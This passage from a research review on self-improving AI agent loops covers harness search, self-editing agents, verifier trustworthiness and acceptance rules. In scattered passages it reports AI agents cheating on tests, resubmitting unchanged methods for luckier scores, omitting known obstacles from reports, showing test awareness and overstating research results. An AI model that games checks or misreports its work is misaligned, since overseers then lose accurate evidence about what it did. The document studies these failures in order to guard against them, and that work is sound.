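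Results on LawBench, a legal benchmark, show the same mixture. Single-attempt success rose by 25 points, mostly on tasks the agent had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. With the new harness, the agent also solved seven tasks it had never solved with the old one, but no longer solved four that it had. On the hard tasks of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, coverage grew more, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. There the harness affects which information the agent sees, as it did in the film question.

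In these experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote the harnesses for much weaker models, so some of the gain may come from Opus 5's own knowledge, passed on as instructions. This can't explain RSEA's gains on household tasks, where the same small model wrote the rules and followed them.

Tools and control code relax the limit further. A program can compute exact answers where a model can only estimate, and it can act without calling the model. For agent B, code that presses the button whenever every field is full would work even if the model did not follow the prompt. The new behaviour is then limited by what the proposer can program and, for tools, by whether the model calls them at the right time.

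### Agents that edit their own code

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that proposes and makes changes to its own Python code. In each round, the best-scoring version so far reads the results of all earlier versions, then picks one improvement and implements it. Benchmark results make up half of the score, and cost and speed a quarter each. The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the share solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

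At first SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it soon wrote tools that edit parts of a file. In round 9 it wrote a tool that parses code to find where a name is defined. The frozen model could have written any of these ordinary programs at the start, but without the loop it would not have had them while it worked on bug reports.

The 50 tasks also guided the search, and Robeyns and colleagues report no separate held-out set, so the 53% is probably too high. The score also fluctuated, dropping from 44% to 27% in round 13 before peaking in round 14. Most later versions still scored well above 17%, so at least part of the gain is probably real. In a second run, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA hardly improved. One of its models already did well on these questions alone, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning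 steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version chosen as a parent reads its own benchmark logs, proposes one feature, and then receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task. Besides the SWE-bench improvement described earlier, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages. The system added better editing tools, ways to handle long contexts and a step in which the agent reviews its own solutions.

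Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so later gains in coding skill could not improve the proposals. In the other, the system always built on its latest version instead of choosing from an archive. The full system did better than both, which suggests that some edits improved the proposer as well as the agent, although the proposer's model never changed. The full system's features also transferred to other models and benchmarks, so they were not specific to one test.

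In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each line of descent edits its code using its own history. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) shares experience across lines. A group of parent agents pools its code patches and task results, and each parent reads the whole pool before modifying its own code. A tool invented in one line can then lead to an edit in another, while the agents remain different from one another.

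### Harness search against extra sampling

A search over harnesses runs the agent many times, and those runs could instead be used for plain retries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, giving each five runs per task. They tested three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness with a single command-line tool. The figures are averages over the three models.

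| Setting | One attempt | Five attempts, one kept | Harness search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, so a model judges the attempts | 68.2% | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| Tests guide the search and pick the result | 67.6% | 82.0% | 69.7% (79.0% if any of five runs may pass) |
| Tasks that the search never used | 63.2% | not applicable | 63.2% |

The last row shows that, on average, the harness did not help on new tasks, so being reusable gave it no advantage over retries, which must be run again on each task. The search ran on 45 tasks, another 10 were used to choose which harness to keep, and the remaining 34 to measure the result. With only 34 tasks and two runs per model, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it rules out anything close to the gain from retries on the full benchmark.

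Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for improving the harness, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that the model can solve. They therefore also tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the agent must work out the rules by playing. The score reflects how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people. The agent could rewrite its harness for each game, while the rival method used the same number of actions to refine its play with a fixed harness. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 77.5 with harness changes and 43.3 without. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it was 38.2 with changes and 21.1 without.

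The agents wrote tools that compare successive images or keep track of routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100. Because each harness served only one game, the experiment did not test transfer to new tasks. It did show that a model can write itself tools that let it achieve results it did not reach through the same amount of further play.

Harness gains sometimes carry over to held-out tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) repeated its search from scratch and tested the results on 112 held-out scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. The second search reached 58.6%, close to the first search's result and 7.1 points above the default agent's 51.5%. Two other search methods, also run a second time, reached 50.6% and 51.2%, no better than the default agent. The outcome depends on the search method as well as the benchmark. The test did not include a comparison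 with extra sampling.

A search can also run out of useful edits. *Veritas* kept four of its 32 proposed edits. Two of them changed only how the harness delivers its verifiers on two benchmarks outside the main evaluation. The other two added general principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. A strict acceptance rule may also reject some good edits, so the low number does not measure the proposer's skill alone.

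*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) gives the proposer, a language model, the larger task of writing a complete program that controls a simulated machine, such as a lunar lander. Each search runs for ten generations of up to 50 programs, and the model builds new programs from the ten best so far. The search scores every program on the same ten episodes, and 100 held-out episodes are used to measure the true gain. In four of the six tasks, the held-out score improved in all ten searches. For the lunar lander, the median rose from −39 to 214.

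In Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The search scores rose, but the held-out scores fell in six of the ten searches, with a median change of −6.4. That split could easily be chance, so the search may not have made the programs worse, but the gains in search score did not carry over. This is probably because picking the best of several hundred programs on ten episodes favours programs that happen to suit those ten.

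### Proposing a training method

A proposer can also write a program that retrains the agent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 write such programs. The programs were meant to reduce ten undesirable behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims, in open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

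For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, wrote up one training method, and trained the target model with it for about 30 minutes. Before training began, another model read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, so the improvement could not come from Claude's own answers to similar questions. After training, a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability.

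On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the same methods were applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

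The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, and because each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 and so probably scored well partly by luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. The study excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 recorded agent runs that involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

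These agents had to design data and a training procedure to teach the target model the right behaviour, but they did not have to write that behaviour down as a rule. The target kept what it learned in its weights. For some failures, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, training the model may be easier than finding a prompt that prevents the failure in every conversation.

### Patches from a failed proof

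Some controllers for physical systems allow more exact edits. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), presents ReachECO, a method that computes a correction from a failed safety proof. In cruise control, for example, a trained controller chooses the car's acceleration from the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. It divides all possible situations into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each.

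To prove that the controller is safe, a program starts with a box containing every allowed starting situation. It uses the equations of motion to compute boxes guaranteed to contain every situation the car could be in one step later, then repeats this for each following step. If no box ever touches the unsafe region, here a collision, the controller is safe. If a box does touch it, the proof fails, and the program can identify the step and cell where this happened.

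Changing the action in that cell often comes too late to prevent a crash, because the car is already too close and too fast. ReachECO therefore looks for another action from which it can prove a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a continuation that stays safe one step longer. It also records situations in which no action can prevent a crash, so that later searches avoid them. Repairs for different failures may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the proof from the first step that the changes affect.

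The result is a table of corrections for particular cells, and the controller acts as before in every other cell. ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained. It changed about 8% of the cells when it had the exact set of situations that lead to a crash, and about 13% when it had only the definition of a crash. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures also made the proof succeed, but changed 97% of the cells. In another task, a controller for a car had no unsafe outcome in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the proof failed. The proof succeeded after ReachECO changed 39 cells. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, because the boxes include situations that the car can't reach.

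Schmidhuber's machine would need a proof that an edit raises expected utility. ReachECO proves only that the system never enters a forbidden region, which is much easier but doesn't show how well the controller otherwise does its job. The method also needs known equations of motion, a controller with a finite number of cells and a failure that can be described as a region to avoid. Its search takes a lot of computation when the repair has to come many steps before the failure, and Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few dimensions.

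A language-model agent that works on websites meets almost none of these conditions, since nobody has equations for how a website or a customer will respond. Control code can still limit its effects to a particular situation, as the patch does. For agent B, a program that acts only when every field on the tenth screen is full leaves the other nine screens untouched, whereas a new line in the prompt may affect them all. This only works if a program can recognise the situation in which the agent fails. A program can easily detect that all the form fields are full, but it can't easily detect that a customer has misunderstood an offer, so that kind of failure has to be fixed by changing the prompt or the weights.

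## How far the verifier can be trusted without a person

In Hu and Tang's experiments, most prompt rewrites after the first made the agent worse, so a loop without human review needs a verifier that stops bad changes. How well it can do this depends on whether its verdicts are based on the rules of logic, a known answer, the behaviour of a running program, or only a model's opinion.

### What a pass establishes

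Proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a pass means the statement is true, whoever wrote the proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves three theorems about self-improving agents in the proof checker Lean. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs but still has to read the formal statements, because Lean can't check whether they express the intended claims. An exact answer key gives similar certainty about a single answer, but not about the reasoning behind it.

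A test suite runs the agent's program on chosen inputs, so a pass establishes correct behaviour only on those inputs, and less than that if the agent cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it excludes them. A loop that counted every pass as a success would be relying on the highest estimate.

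A simulator, such as a game or a model of a drone in flight, scores a whole attempt by its consequences. The score is exact for the simulated world, but a policy that relies on a quirk of that world can still fail outside it.

A learned judge is a model that has learned from examples to recognize good work. Asking it several times removes some of its randomness. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) considers a judge that accepts each correct item with probability at least 2/3 and each incorrect one with probability at most 1/3. A majority vote over *N* independent runs then errs with probability at most e^(−*N*/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. But if the judge accepts some wrong answer two times in three, the majority vote will almost certainly accept it. Repeated calls to one model are also unlikely to be independent. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence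 that a judge is consistent, but its correctness needs separate evidence.

The agent's own account of its work is the weakest verifier. After filling in nine screens, Agent B might well report that it has completed the form when the website has no record of a submission. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that its newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

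A well-grounded verifier may still check too little. For the airline agent, a program can determine from the logs whether a confirmation came before every cancellation, but some kind of judge has to assess whether the customer understood what they were confirming.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Using a model to judge another model's work, or its own, makes sense only if judging is easier than doing. Language models often recognise a right answer more reliably than they produce one, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this gap. The factual form is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. The computational form appears in puzzles such as sudoku, where checking a filled grid takes a minute and filling it can take an hour. The aesthetic form appears in work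 such as prose, which a reader can recognise as excellent without being able to write it.

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual form by teaching eight open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, invented facts such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained the models on sentences stating the facts and, after every pass through the data, asked them to produce the answer and to judge a proposed one. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly.

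They also found that after training on sentences with a replacement answer, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A self-judging agent that works with changing information, such as an airline's fare rules, could likewise keep approving outdated answers.

The gap between producing and verifying facts also closes at both extremes of web coverage. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from two decades. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage, and could do both for those with the most. A model's own verification therefore adds most for facts it can recognise but not recall.

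Even a verifier that is better at judging changes than the proposer is at making them may accept many harmful ones. Suppose one in ten proposed changes helps and the rest do harm, and the verifier judges 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts nine of the ten helpful changes and nine of the 90 harmful ones, so half the changes the loop adopts are harmful. A verifier that rejected everything would also be right 90% of the time. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues credit a verifier only for accuracy beyond what it would get by always returning the more common verdict.

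Checking a change to an agent may be harder than proposing one. Anyone can write a new prompt line in a minute, but whether it helps depends on how the agent then behaves in every situation it might meet.

### A gate that cannot exist

Moser and colleagues prove that, in general, no automatic check can accept every improvement to an agent and reject every other change. They treat an agent as a program *p* and define its performance *J*(*p*) as 1 if *p*, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and as 0 otherwise. A candidate *q* improves on the incumbent *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate, which combines the verifier and the acceptance rule, is a program *V* that always stops, with *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The theorem is that no gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

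1. Take an incumbent *p* that outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Build a candidate *q* that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself. If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, *q* outputs 0. If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0, *q* outputs 1. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. Suppose the gate accepts *q*. Then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so the gate is not sound.
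4. Suppose the gate rejects *q*. Then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so the gate is not complete.

The gate always stops, so *q* always stops, and one of the last two cases must occur. For the ten-screen form, *q* would be a harness that runs the gate on its own code and presses "submit" only if the gate rejects it. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and takes at least two values, one better than the other.

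A weaker requirement is that a search through a list of proposals return any one improvement if the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that this fails too, even when the search program can read the code that generates the list. Their list starts with a candidate *q*, and every later entry is a copy of the incumbent *p*. When *q* runs, it carries out the search on this list, then outputs 0 if the search returned *q* and 1 if it did not. If the search returns *q*, it has returned a candidate that is no improvement. If it doesn't, *q* is an improvement and the search has missed it, since every other entry is a copy of *p*.

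Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3, and stops for every sequence of flips. Then there are only finitely many sequences to consider, so an ordinary program can run them all, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from building *q* directly, but *q* still exists, and a proposer that sees enough accept and reject decisions can learn to predict the gate.

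A gate can be sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Schmidhuber's machine is a more useful sound gate that accepts only changes with a proof, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

### What time limits restore

The proof depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Suppose the gate instead uses a score *J*_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within *T* steps, considers at most *B* proposals, and allows a fixed time to generate each one. It can then run the incumbent and every proposal for *T* steps and return the first proposal that scores higher. This procedure always finishes, returns only proposals that improve *J*_T, and finds one whenever the proposals include one.

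The search runs each proposal for up to *T* steps, so it takes more than *T* steps in total. The self-referring candidate carries out this whole search inside itself, so here it can't finish within *T* steps and scores 0.

These guarantees apply to the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. The initial agent solves all ten tasks but always takes slightly longer than the time limit, so its bounded score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another.

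| Update | Right within the limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The example is extreme, but it requires neither an adversary nor self-reference. Any loop that scores agents under a time limit favours quick answers in the same way. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally scoring the agent with a much larger limit, which would count the slow successes that the usual limit misses. It is an open problem how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

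The impossibility theorem has little bearing on ordinary loops. It guarantees that every gate has some candidate that defeats it, but gives no estimate of how often a normal proposer would write one. The candidate in the proof is a program built around a copy of the gate, whereas an ordinary proposal might be a language model's addition of a line about cancellations to a prompt. Real loops also run under time limits with a finite number of proposals, so the positive result applies to them. Moser and colleagues make both points, and note that for a single gate their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. They contribute the explicit candidate, the extension to search, and the conditions under which guarantees return.

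A milder, more realistic version of the candidate *q* only has to recognise a test and behave better during it, without needing a copy of the gate. OpenAI's system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. That is a reason to make tests closely resemble real use.

The theorems cover only programs that always return a verdict, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person. This does not settle whether the person would judge any better.

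### When the agent writes its own tests

Many loops start without a test suite, and the agent writes one as it goes. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with seven language models that wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model read its current program, its own tests and their results, then submitted new versions of both the program and the tests. Guo and colleagues scored the final program on 30 hidden games, under slightly different conditions that the model could not observe, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action.

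With no other check on what the loop adopted, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest passed all its own tests but scored 0 in the game, compared with 68 for random play.

Some models never found a useful strategy, and their tests were too easy to reveal the failure. Others found one and then lost it. In one run of Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%. This can happen without cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game writes the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

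Guo and colleagues give a bound on what any rule can do with such evidence. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between what the agent sees after a harmless change and what it sees after a harmful one. It is 0 if the two look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.2, at least one of the error rates is 40% or more, however cleverly the rule uses the evidence. The bound applies only where the evidence really is this uninformative, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that an agent's own tests always are.

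The remedy, SEAL, keeps the agent's tests for debugging but doesn't use them to decide whether to adopt a change. Instead, the loop runs both the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of games that are hidden from the agent and separate from those used for the final evaluation. It keeps the incumbent if the candidate scores clearly lower. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted the change.

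On Breakout, SEAL gave higher final scores than the unprotected loop for all six models. With Gemini-3-Flash the average rose from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of a human player. Rules applied to the agent's own tests did less well. One allowed the agent only to make its tests stricter, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. Each rule left four of the six models with lower scores than no protection. Because there were only three runs per model and they varied a lot, the improvement across all six models is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

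It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the hidden audit. In a second comparison, with four models and the same number of proposals for each method, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests, but returned to the incumbent whenever a candidate failed, reached 13.9. Being able to keep the old version may therefore account for most of the gain. On the larger set of Breakout runs, where the number of proposals differed between methods, the same gate did much worse than SEAL with four models, did about equally well with a fifth, and exceeded the time limit with the sixth.

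Keeping the audit's details from the agents also seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues showed the agents the audit's numerical scores, final results were lower for five of the six models and the same for the sixth. Detailed feedback did help in Lu's experiment, where a search program had to repair small logical programs with eight inputs, choosing among 2,187 possibilities. It needed 1,094 checks on average with only a pass or fail verdict, and about ten when the checker also returned an input on which the attempt had failed. Lu's checker tried all 256 possible inputs, so only a correct program could pass. An audit that covers a sample of games can't reveal its details as safely, because an agent may use them to fit the sample.

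SEAL's audit did not always rank programs correctly. In a longer run, it accepted two early versions and rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted version scored higher than the first on the audit (14.2 against 12.7) but lower on the final evaluation (13.8 against 17.6). Like any finite test set, the audit is subject to noise. It can also only choose among the programs the proposer finds. In Pong, two of four models lost every point with and without SEAL.

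### Judging without an executable check

The Atari study could use a hidden audit because a game returns a score. For work such as planning research, the only standard may be what experts prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can stand in for the experts. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

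To obtain labels, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, four to each question, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Keeping only revised scores in which the researcher was strongly confident raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to about 77%. Human review would therefore also be a weak verifier on less clear-cut pairs. The labels also record what researchers prefer, and nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see which research turns out better.

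Changing the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. This is a problem for a loop, which normally compares rival answers to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, although 18 pairs are too few for a reliable estimate.

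A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general benchmarks for agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Still, none of them scored close to the researchers.

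Agents also misjudge their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, which Epoch could detect because it could measure the gain. A loop that relied only on the write-ups would have adopted the methods.

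Using several automatic reviewers doesn't solve the problem if the agent chooses which one to believe. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both. The agents had asked several AI reviewing tools for comments, and the tools identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them. They gave the most weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

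A learned judge can do better when people keep correcting it. In *Verifine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model that explains its decisions in words and predicts the car's path. The judge was Claude Opus 5 with a list of scoring criteria, and a smaller model learned to imitate it to make scoring cheaper. In each round, with no person involved, the judge identified the driving model's weaknesses, the loop chose training examples to address them, and the judge's scores served as the training reward.

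The judge's reliability depended on which cases it saw. On first-round test cases, the small judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72. On the harder cases that later became the focus, the correlation was 0.07, so its scores carried almost no information. Experts then scored a selection of these cases, and an agent revised the judge's criteria to match. The agent brought the remaining disagreements back to the experts, who could correct the judge or change their own scores. Afterwards the correlation on the hard cases was 0.74. The scenario sets were small, with 433 ordinary and 179 challenging scenarios over two rounds.

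The driving model's average score for its explanations rose from 60.6 to 67.3 with the first judge, and to 71.6 with the third. A separate judge with access to reference answers gave these scores, and its correlation with human scores was 0.82. The error in the predicted path hardly changed, from 2.14 to 2.12 metres, so the evidence for better explanations is stronger than the evidence for better driving.

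Zhou and colleagues checked whether the judge was failing by comparing its scores with those of the reference-based judge on a fixed set of human-checked cases. If the scores diverged or progress stopped, the loop requested human help. Without such a comparison, a judge whose scores no longer reflect performance can keep rewarding the agent, and the loop will record steady improvement whether or not there is any.

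### Where a loop can run without review

On this evidence, a loop can reasonably adopt changes without review when a program the agent can't edit scores the outcome. That covers formal proofs, code with hidden tests, games, and tasks like the ten-screen form, where the website records whether a submission arrived. People still have to check the results for cheating. Tests the agent wrote itself are useful for finding bugs, but it is unsafe to adopt a change based on them alone.

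How far a verifier can be trusted without a person varies within fields of work as well as between them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used research agents to reduce undesirable behaviours in small models, and the agents could work largely unattended because a program scored every method on benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly reports that agents' progress has been in tasks where success is easy to verify. There is no comparable score for deciding which behaviours matter or which research question deserves a month of work, and the results on *TASTE* give no support for leaving those decisions to a model.

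Tasks that need a learned judge, such as explaining a driving decision, fall in between. A loop can run on its own between recalibrations, with people reviewing the judge instead of the changes. The reviewers have to test the judge on the agent's latest output, because a judge that was reliable on last month's failures may be unreliable on new ones. No study here measures how long a judge stays reliable, so a fixed recalibration schedule is hard to justify.

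People can also turn part of a vague goal into a check. The airline can require its agent to obtain a confirmation before every cancellation, and a program can then enforce this in every conversation. If the rule annoys customers who have already asked twice to cancel, those conversations will still pass the check, so someone at the airline has to notice the problem.

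## Deciding which changes to adopt and undoing bad ones

A loop can adopt changes that make the agent worse even when its verifier is about as trustworthy as possible, such as a website's record of submitted forms. The verifier scores each attempt correctly, but the loop evaluates the whole agent on a limited set of tasks, so part of any measured difference between two versions comes from which tasks were in the set. The greedy rule adopts any candidate with a higher average without accounting for this.

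### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Suppose a loop tests K candidates in a round and considers only the one with the highest measured gain. That candidate is probably better than the others, but measurement error probably also favored it, so its measured gain overstates its true gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang work out its size for a simple model. The true effects of the candidates vary around a mean μ with standard deviation s, and each measurement adds an error with standard deviation e. Measured gains then have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²), and h² = s²/σ² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. Finally, κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. On average, the best-looking candidate has

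measured gain = μ + σκ,

true gain = μ + h²σκ,

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ.

For example, four candidates might have true effects with a mean of −2 points and a spread s of 2 points, each measured with an error e of 6 points. Testing on about 28 tasks gives an error of that size when candidate and incumbent differ on one task in ten. The measured effects then have a spread σ of 6.3 points, and h², the share of their variance that comes from true differences, is 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring candidate has a measured effect of −2 + 6.5 = +4.5 points but a true effect of −2 + 0.65 = −1.35 points.

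The greedy rule would adopt a candidate in 85% of such rounds. After 20 rounds with fresh tasks and equally poor proposals, it would have adopted about 17 changes with an average logged gain of nearly 6 points, but the agent would be about 20 points worse.

The expected true gain is positive when the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², which is 18 points in this example. The loop could calculate this threshold if it had the values of μ, s and e.

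| Tasks | Error (e) | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 6 | +4.5 | −1.35 | 18 |
| 250 | 2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Testing on more tasks quickly reduces the overstatement but doesn't improve the candidates. Even with perfect measurement, the best of four would gain only 0.06 points on average. With proposals this poor, keeping the incumbent is nearly always right.

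### What happens over a whole run

Hu and Tang then measured the effect in real loops. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on the same small set of questions every round. Hu and Tang used 600 held-out questions to measure each version's true effect to within about two points. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

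The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and rewrites lowered performance by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. When rewrites were tested on 16 questions, the best-scoring rewrite's true advantage over the others was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

In a larger study, planned in advance with eight runs per configuration, the loops' final scores on their own 16 questions exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an already competent instruction, again with 16 questions, the measured gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The prompt optimiser GEPA also overestimated its improvement on TREC, which was 38.8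 points as measured with 16 validation questions, while the true figure was 19.2.

None of the stricter acceptance rules in the planned study beat the greedy rule over whole runs. One rule, which chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points below greedy on average. Another, which used a threshold like the one in the table with μ and s taken from a pilot run, finished 2.1 points below. Both differences could be chance. An ordinary significance test did clearly worse than greedy on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

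This may be partly because reusing a test set makes the greedy rule stricter than it looks. An incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score, which later candidates must beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It is consistent with their data, in which measured gains were less inflated for changes adopted against a previously selected incumbent, but they did not isolate the cause.

A stricter rule also rejects good changes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the condition for a rule to improve the agent on average:

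παG > (1 − π)βL.

Here π is the share of proposals that help, G is their average gain, and L is the average loss from the rest. The rule accepts helpful proposals with probability α and harmful ones with probability β. In the earlier example of a verifier that is right 90% of the time (π = 0.1, α = 0.9, β = 0.1), the agent improves as long as G exceeds L, even though half of the adopted changes do harm. With G = 10 points and L = 2, it gains 0.72 points per proposal. A stricter rule with α = 0.3 and β = 0.02 accepts 80% fewer harmful changes, but the agent gains only 0.26 points per proposal.

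Even if the greedy rule chooses reasonably well, its score is a poor measure of progress. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop never uses for selection. This uses a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget, removes the average bias, and cuts the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so reliably detecting small improvements takes several hundred questions.

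### Bets against "no improvement"

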